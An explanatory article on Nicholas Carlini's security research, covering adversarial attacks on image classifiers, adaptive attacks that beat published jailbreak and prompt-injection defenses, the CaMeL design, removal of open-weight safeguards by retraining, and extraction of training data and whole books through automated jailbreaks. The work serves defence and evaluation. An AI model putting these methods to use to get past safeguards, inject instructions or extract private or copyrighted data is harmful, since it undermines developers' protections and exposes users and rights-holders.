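# Nicholas Carlini on attacking machine learning models and the limits of AI defenses

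## Who Nicholas Carlini is and how he broke image-classifier defenses

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who attacks machine learning models, starting with image classifiers. In his best-known papers, he takes a defense that other researchers have published, works out why it seems to work, and breaks it. He has also recovered training data and weights that model owners meant to keep private, and he writes for a general audience about how useful and how dangerous language models are.

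Carlini earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley in 2018 under David Wagner, then joined Google Brain, an AI research group. His homepage lists six best-paper awards from security and machine learning conferences. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, and in March 2025 he left for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Career Update*, a public post about the move, Carlini (2025) wrote that research on security flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", that DeepMind's leadership did not share this belief, and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he started. He kept the details of his complaints private, so the post gives only an outline of his side. He had also considered founding a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a faculty job. He chose Anthropic mainly because a company that trains large models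 would let him influence their design before release. He committed to only one year in the post, but stayed longer. Willison (2026), a software blogger, passed on a press report that placed him among Anthropic staff due to meet the US Commerce Department.

### Some terms

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output fastest. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with a few pixel values altered so that the model labels it "dog".

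A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and is allowed to do. In most of the work below, the attacker has white-box access, meaning they can see all the model's weights, and may alter the image only within a set limit. A common limit is 8/255, which means each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it targets.

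Three collections of test images come up repeatedly in this research. MNIST contains small grayscale handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel color pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a minimization problem. The attacker starts from an image x, picks a wrong label t as the target, and looks for a new image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

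‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the size of the change, measured here as the squared Euclidean distance between the two images. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the labels other than the target, and the target's logit is subtracted from it. So f is positive while some other label has a higher logit than the target, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant κ sets how far beyond that point the attacker keeps pushing the target's logit above the others, and c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change.

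For example, an attack might start with a picture of a cat, with "dog" as the target, κ at zero, and logits of 6 for cat and 2 for dog, so f is 4. After some steps along the gradient, the logits are 4.5 and 4, and f is 0.5. When they reach 4.2 for cat and 4.3 for dog, the difference is −0.1, so the outer maximum sets f to 0, and the model classifies the picture as "dog". After that, only the distance term affects the search, moving the picture back toward the original as long as the model still classifies it as "dog". With κ at 3, the search would continue until "dog" led by 3, producing an example that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

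If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the picture's label doesn't change, but if c is too large, the search moves too quickly toward the wrong label and alters the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore found c by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value they tried.

Much of the attack's strength came from the choice of f. The two researchers compared seven candidates and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier papers had mostly suggested. Losses of this kind depend on the classifier's probabilities, which barely change near an ordinary image when the classifier is confident. The average gradient there was about 2⁻²⁰, compared with 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search is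 roughly a million times too large once the search is under way. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so a loss based on them can use one value of c throughout.

The attack found an adversarial example for every image tried on all three datasets. Two of its three versions, one counting changed pixels and one measuring Euclidean distance, needed changes two to ten times smaller than those made by the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, the version that limits the largest change to any pixel could make the classifier give a picture any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change no person would notice.

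### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to break defensive distillation, a method from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient.

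The defender first trains a network that divides its logits by a "temperature" T, typically 100, before the softmax. The defender then uses this network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, again at temperature T, and sets T back to 1 when using the second network.

That last step explains the results. To reach high confidence despite the division by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. In a short note that same July, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Logits of 6 and 2 give probabilities of about 98% and 2%. Logits of 600 and 200 give a second probability so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds both it and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in.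 But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change their ranking, so the adversarial examples still exist.

Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the success rate of Papernot's own attack on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation gave no protection against it. The full Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time. Distillation did raise the average Euclidean change it needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but this was a small gain compared with the reported drop in attack success to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after the division.

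### Ten detectors

Other defenders tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, first against an attacker who did not know the detector existed and then against one who did.

One detector retrained the classifier with an extra label meaning "adversarial". On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and David Wagner ran their attack on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. When the detector was a separate network, they combined its output with the classifier's logits into a single function with one extra class and attacked that. A third kind of detector measured how typical an image's activations were in the network's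 last hidden layer. It failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the one based on dropout was the hardest to beat. It runs the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flags any image on which the runs disagree. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it. It still caught 60% from the first adaptive attack, which was built like the ones that had beaten the other detectors, so the defense would have looked like a success if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. They then wrote a new loss function to make the target label win in many randomly thinned networks at once, and the resulting attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. The change needed on CIFAR-10 was five times larger than without the defense,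 though still invisible, and they called dropout the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 many defenders were testing against strong iterative attacks, and their results looked good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker without a usable gradient, much as distillation had. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

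Defenses can remove the useful gradient in several ways, and each has its own remedy. Thermometer encoding replaces every pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This is a step function, so it has no useful gradient. The attackers ran the defense unchanged when computing the model's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

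Another defense resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw misled the attacker about the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solved this problem and reduced the model's accuracy to zero, although the defense's designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible. PixelDefend cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it. This requires such a long chain of computation that the gradient fades on the way back, but the smooth-approximation trick worked there too.

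Athalye and colleagues also listed results that should make a defender suspicious. One is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Another is random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A third is an attack failing even when there is no limit on how much it can change the image. Thermometer encoding had shown the first of these signs in its designers' own evaluation, where adversarial examples made for a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

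### Thirteen more defenses

Defenders took the advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks had risen from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defenses from the main machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

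k-Winners-Take-All is a clear case, because its designers set out to destroy the gradient. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps abruptly as the image changes. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training, a method that teaches a network on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard gradient attack for ten times as many steps as the designers had. It found adversarial examples only by luck. When they plotted the loss around an image they saw a series of flat plateaus with cliffs between them, so the slope at any one point gave no information about the wider terrain. They estimated the slope over a larger neighborhood instead, averaging across 20,000 random nudges of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

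The table compares the designers' figures with the results of the adaptive attacks, all with changes of about 8/255. The first four rows come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last comes from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defense | Images | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
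| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation or the attack did not find one. A test with a fixed set of attacks cannot distinguish these cases, so a defense that happens to disable those attacks will score as well as one that works. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness. A defender also has to rule out every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Many of the evaluations that failed in 2020 were described as adaptive but reused an attack written to beat an earlier defense.

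Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and they left open that some of those ideas could help if implemented and tested well. The designers of twelve defenses accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth never replied. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defenses from top machine learning venues.

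In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own analysis, but this may not remain true. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break image defenses on their own.

### What held up

Adversarial training survived the attacks. At each training step, the defender runs an attack on the current network to find the worst change within the limit, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. The version that lasted comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that a network trained against a strong gradient attack will resist every other attack that relies on gradients, and supported this with experiments. Athalye and colleagues tested the method as one of their nine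 defenses and could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255 of its range. The protection mainly covers the kind of change used in training, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to changes measured in another way.

Carlini has also worked on certified robustness, which offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer. The underlying method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. A larger majority extends the guarantee to larger changes. But ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images.

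Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, dealt with this by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. They used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and an off-the-shelf classifier, and retrained neither. One pass of the denoiser worked better than the many small passes used in image generation, probably because each extra pass adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original. On ImageNet they certified the correct answer for 71.1% of images against any change of Euclidean size 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The figure dropped to 29.5% at size 2.0 and to 13.1% at 3.0, where earlier methods did better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, reached 53.0% at size 1.5 and put the previous best at 36.0%.

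These sizes are tiny. A Euclidean change of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 color values of an ImageNet picture, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step. The usual limit in ImageNet attack tests is 4/255 for every value, which allows a Euclidean change of about 6. So the guarantee holds, but it covers a much smaller region than the one adversarial training tries to protect.

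### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has improved considerably since 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the leaderboard's data from July 2026 and reported that the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy on untouched images and 75.28% under attack, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255 of its range. People barely notice changes that small, yet the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images, which are very small and come from ten classes. On ImageNet, where the limit is half as large, the 30 models on the leaderboard average 46.69% accuracy under attack.

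Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The top robust CIFAR-10 model scores 5.9 points below the best undefended one, and the ten most robust ImageNet models score an average of 13 points below the best undefended ImageNet model. Part of the gap exists because robust models use older or smaller network designs. Bunzel found that robust models scored an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than undefended networks of the same design.

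A fixed set of attacks is a weaker test than Carlini's papers call for. It is easier to justify here because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* notes, leaderboards that use a fixed set have barred defenses that are hard to evaluate, including those that rely on randomness or on steps without a gradient. Scores still depend on the choice of attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model scores 48.4% under a plain 100-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

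The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count date from 2024, and much of the field has since turned to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, describes robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved". The paper also points out that such robustness was only ever a necessary condition for security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at eight brightness steps. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit.

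## Attacks on the defenses of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to answer anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user, and the model follows them. Prompt injection is most dangerous with agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and file storage, because the hidden instructions can make an agent forward private documents or send money.

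### From pixels to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can follow the gradient on an image by changing its pixels in tiny steps, but text changes only in whole tokens, and replacing one can change the output abruptly. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient usually points toward numbers that match no real token. The goal is also harder to define, because there is no formula for whether a reply helps with a forbidden request. Attackers instead use a proxy, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing.

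*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that the text attacks of the time often failed on chat models, even when brute force showed that a working input existed. Models that also accept pictures were easy to attack by altering the pixels. Carlini and his co-authors guessed that better text attacks would do equally well, and one appeared within weeks, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). This attack uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. The result is a string of apparent nonsense, which the attacker adds to a request. A single string could work for many requests, and strings found on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the attackers couldn't see.

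Still, gradient search never became as dependable on text as it is on images. The 2023 attack needs about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic attack on a small budget.

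The twelve defenses work in four ways:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to block jailbreaks.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text.
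- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call.

Every attacker repeatedly proposed inputs, scored them, kept the best and revised them. The gradient attacker used the 2023 method, and the team ran it only on RPO. The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that the team kept updating to favor whatever had scored well, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts based on their results, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The team put no tight limit on computing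 power, reasoning that a defense isn't secure if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware.

Gradient search beat RPO 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on one model without information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

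The table shows the search attacker's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, files, chat and travel bookings.

| Defense | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
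| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The two prompting defenses made almost no difference. PIGuard helped most, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. The search attacker did worse on GPT-5 Mini, where it succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to close that gap, but did not test this.

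Every scenario was beaten by at least one contestant. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, people collectively beat all of them and the search beat 69%. The comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best beat 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. The headline rates therefore show that a persistent attacker can get through, but they don't measure how often a casual one will.

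### The argument from image research

Carlini had predicted something like this in a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which he described his own field as a cautionary tale. Any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, the goal is easy to state, and gradient descent finds the failures automatically. Yet after more than nine thousand papers in ten years, he said, researchers had made "very limited progress". One defense he showed, from a top security conference, rose from 92% to 100% accuracy under its designers' own attack. When Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell to 5%.

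Carlini expected defenses to fare worse for language models than for image models, mainly because nobody can check them quickly. He could tell within two days whether a new image defense worked, and he thought no one could do that for a language model. He also argued that the worst case matters even to people who worry more about accidents than attackers, because a behavior that someone can't trigger by trying hard is very unlikely to happen by chance.

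The analogy largely holds for why the twelve defenses failed. As with the image defenses, their designers tested them against attacks that weren't built to beat them. But "very limited" is a bit harsh even for images, because adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2018. Carlini is right, though, that progress slowed after 2020. Text may also be easier to defend. When a questioner raised this, Carlini agreed that a text prompt gives an attacker far fewer dimensions to work with than an image, but said he was more concerned about evaluation.

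The most important difference from image models is that defenders of language models have more options. Image researchers tried to make the model itself withstand an attacker who could see all its weights, and Carlini allowed that this may have been too hard a problem. A company running a chatbot can hide the weights, watch for suspicious use and limit what the model's output can trigger. I would therefore apply his pessimism mostly to models without such safeguards. He advised his audience to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

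### Safeguards on open-weight models

Publishers of open-weight models have none of those options, because anyone can download the model and retrain it. A little retraining removes ordinary refusals, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and described it as the first to withstand rigorous attack. Carlini defeated it "quite quickly", according to the show notes for *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

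*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which Carlini co-wrote, gives the full results of retesting TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material toward random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR scrambles dangerous knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model to keep it scrambled during later retraining. Its designers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 retraining steps.

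Qi and colleagues first reran the designers' attacks on RepNoise with the same code and settings, but shuffled the training examples and repeated each attack five times. At two of the learning rates (the size of each training step), the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they used a multiple-choice test of biological weapons knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. The designers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third brought the score back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

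Other small changes mattered as well:

- Replacing the designers' retraining code with a widely used standard version made the attacks on both defenses more reliable.
- Starting the retraining more gently defeated TAR consistently. The defense had worked partly by making the first few steps unstable, so the attack damaged the model before it could learn anything. This resembles the obfuscated gradients of the image defenses.
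- Putting the test questions in the model's normal chat format raised an early TAR model from 25% to above 45% with no retraining, so much of the knowledge was still there.

A later version of TAR fixed the chat-format problem, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on a school mathematics test, down from 74.4% without the safeguard. Qi and colleagues tested only two methods and acknowledged that such safeguards may still make attacks harder. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that two attacks that need little compute and no retraining raised success rates against newer safeguards from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

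*Deep Ignorance* (2025) took a more basic approach by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering existing knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. That much retraining also probably costs only about $200 for models of that size, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost grows with larger models. Filtering seems to me the better of the two approaches because it doesn't depend on hiding knowledge that is still in the weights.

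### CaMeL

Carlini has also helped build a defense. CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), makes no attempt to recognize an injection. It assumes that untrusted text may fool a model and limits what can happen next. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

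1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees the email's text.
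4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, it stops and asks the user.

Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step, because the program is written before any model reads them. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier two-model design had the same weakness, which CaMeL addresses with its labels and policy check. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, highlighted CaMeL's use of established security engineering instead of relying on AI to detect attacks.

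The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, the figure that Tallam and Miller (2025) cite in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The revised version gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A later rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a much larger loss of usefulness. Without the policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Turning the checks on stopped every attack but made the agent far less useful. Separating CaMeL's two models is therefore not enough, and a lot depends on how the policies are written.

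Users and companies must write the policies and keep them up to date. People who have to approve many actions also tend to start approving everything. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, add that the second model slows the agent down. They estimate that a batch of ten emails would take more than ten seconds. Developers must also give the privileged model the format of each tool's output in advance, which means documenting every tool, although *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

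Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If the user says "do what this file says", the file's instructions are the task, and CaMeL's designers excluded that case from their threat model. For similar reasons, Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of the twelve defenses they attacked. Their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios because the plan doesn't depend on the untrusted text, but they noted that such designs suit a limited set of tasks.

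CaMeL seems to work where it applies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time on an undefended agent and between 22.2% and 50.0% of the time against the other defenses. A strict version of CaMeL, with policies extended to cover the agent's final answer, stopped all of them.

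### How defenders have replied

CaMeL doesn't defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Anthropic's main defense against them is a layer of classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It reported in early 2025 that these Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The set was fixed, so Carlini's usual objection applies. The company's stronger claim is based on people trying to break the system. As Willison noted in June 2026, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, against its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind that month's dispute with the US government over Claude Fable 5 potentially narrow.

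An attacker who needs a new trick for every question may give up because of the effort, even if each trick exists. The results of Nasr and colleagues support this only weakly, since filters raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46. But their search attacker could see the filter's confidence score and try again without penalty. A company can hide the score and close accounts that keep triggering the filter, so attacks may take a good deal more effort in practice.

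Other defenders have started testing against attackers who adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which stays the same however an attacker rewords an injection. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for variety as well as success. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. This is the best result covered here for a model defending itself. However, the models were small, the attackers had only black-box access, and the training attacks targeted the original model. In the adversarial training that lasted for images, the attacks targeted the model as it improved.

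The defense in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) is closer to CaMeL. Ordinary code decides which actions to allow, using only trusted inputs, and Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change that decision. This guarantee doesn't cover the text of the answer, where the defense stopped 94% of attacks in a fixed test and 87% of adaptive attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt injection defenses against an automated adaptive attacker. On one model, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Defenses that restrict an agent's actions tended to be more secure, but most of the ten were either insecure or made the agent less useful. Attacks worked best on tasks where the user let the content the agent read determine its actions, and CaMeL can't plan for tasks of this kind.

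### Can AI break defenses unaided?

Carlini and his co-authors built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which a language model receives a paper describing an image defense, along with its code, and must write a program that defeats the defense. Success is easy to check and would be useful research in itself. The team filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable ones and got the code of only 46 to run. These gave 51 real defenses, and the team added 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

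In March 2025 an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. The agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The ideas behind the two sets are similar, so much of the difficulty lay in the real defenses' messy research code. Giving the model the published attack on a defense didn't help much. A success on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defense is broken, because the team may have run some defenses with poor settings.

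Those models are now old, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so 21% is a poor guide to what current ones can do. AI attackers are already effective at prompt injection. The attacker in *AutoDojo* is a language model that guesses what kind of defense it faces, writes a new injection and learns only whether it worked. Ma and colleagues report that, on one agent, this attacker got through four of the five defenses that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks.

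## Extracting training data and weights, and the limits of data protections

The attacks described so far make a model misbehave. In his other main line of work, Carlini recovers a model's training text or its weights.

### Memorization

A language model learns by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text. Most of what it learns is general, but it also retains some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization. This matters because the text may include people's contact details, leaked documents and copyrighted books.

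Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed how to get such passages out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had the model generate 600,000 passages and ranked them by signs of memorization, mainly low perplexity, which means that the model predicted the passage well. But a passage that repeats one word also has low perplexity, so they looked for text that GPT-2 predicted well but that a smaller model predicted poorly or a file-compression program could not shrink much. For example, no compressor can shrink a long string of random characters much, so a model that predicts one confidently was almost certainly trained on it.

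The team picked 1,800 candidates and checked them by searching the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data itself. About a third (604) were genuine training data. According to Carlini's homepage, they included personal information, random numbers and web addresses from leaked email dumps. Some each appeared in only one training document.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) measured how common memorization is by giving models the beginning of a training passage and counting how often they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Larger models memorized more, passages that appeared many times in the training data were more likely to be reproduced, and longer prompts recovered more. Each effect was roughly logarithmic, so every tenfold increase added a similar amount. With a six-billion-parameter model, lengthening the prompt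 from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share of test passages recovered from 33% to 65%. The test set contained many repeated passages, so these rates don't apply to training data in general. A failed extraction is weak evidence that a passage was not memorized, since a longer prompt might have worked.

Chat models at first seemed safer because their developers train them to converse rather than continue a document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and emit training text, which showed that chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and they estimated that a bigger budget would yield around a gigabyte. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact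 matches of at least 50 tokens with a huge collection of public web text.

### Whole books, and the courts

Later work moved from passages to books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reported that Llama 3 and later models from Meta had memorized some books about ten times more extensively than the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers could rebuild one heavily memorized book from a single opening prompt.

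Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried commercial chat models, which have safeguards against this. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60% of the next stretch of text, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or until they reached their query limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a simple automated jailbreak on those two that tries many variants of the request. The table shows the best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches.

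| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

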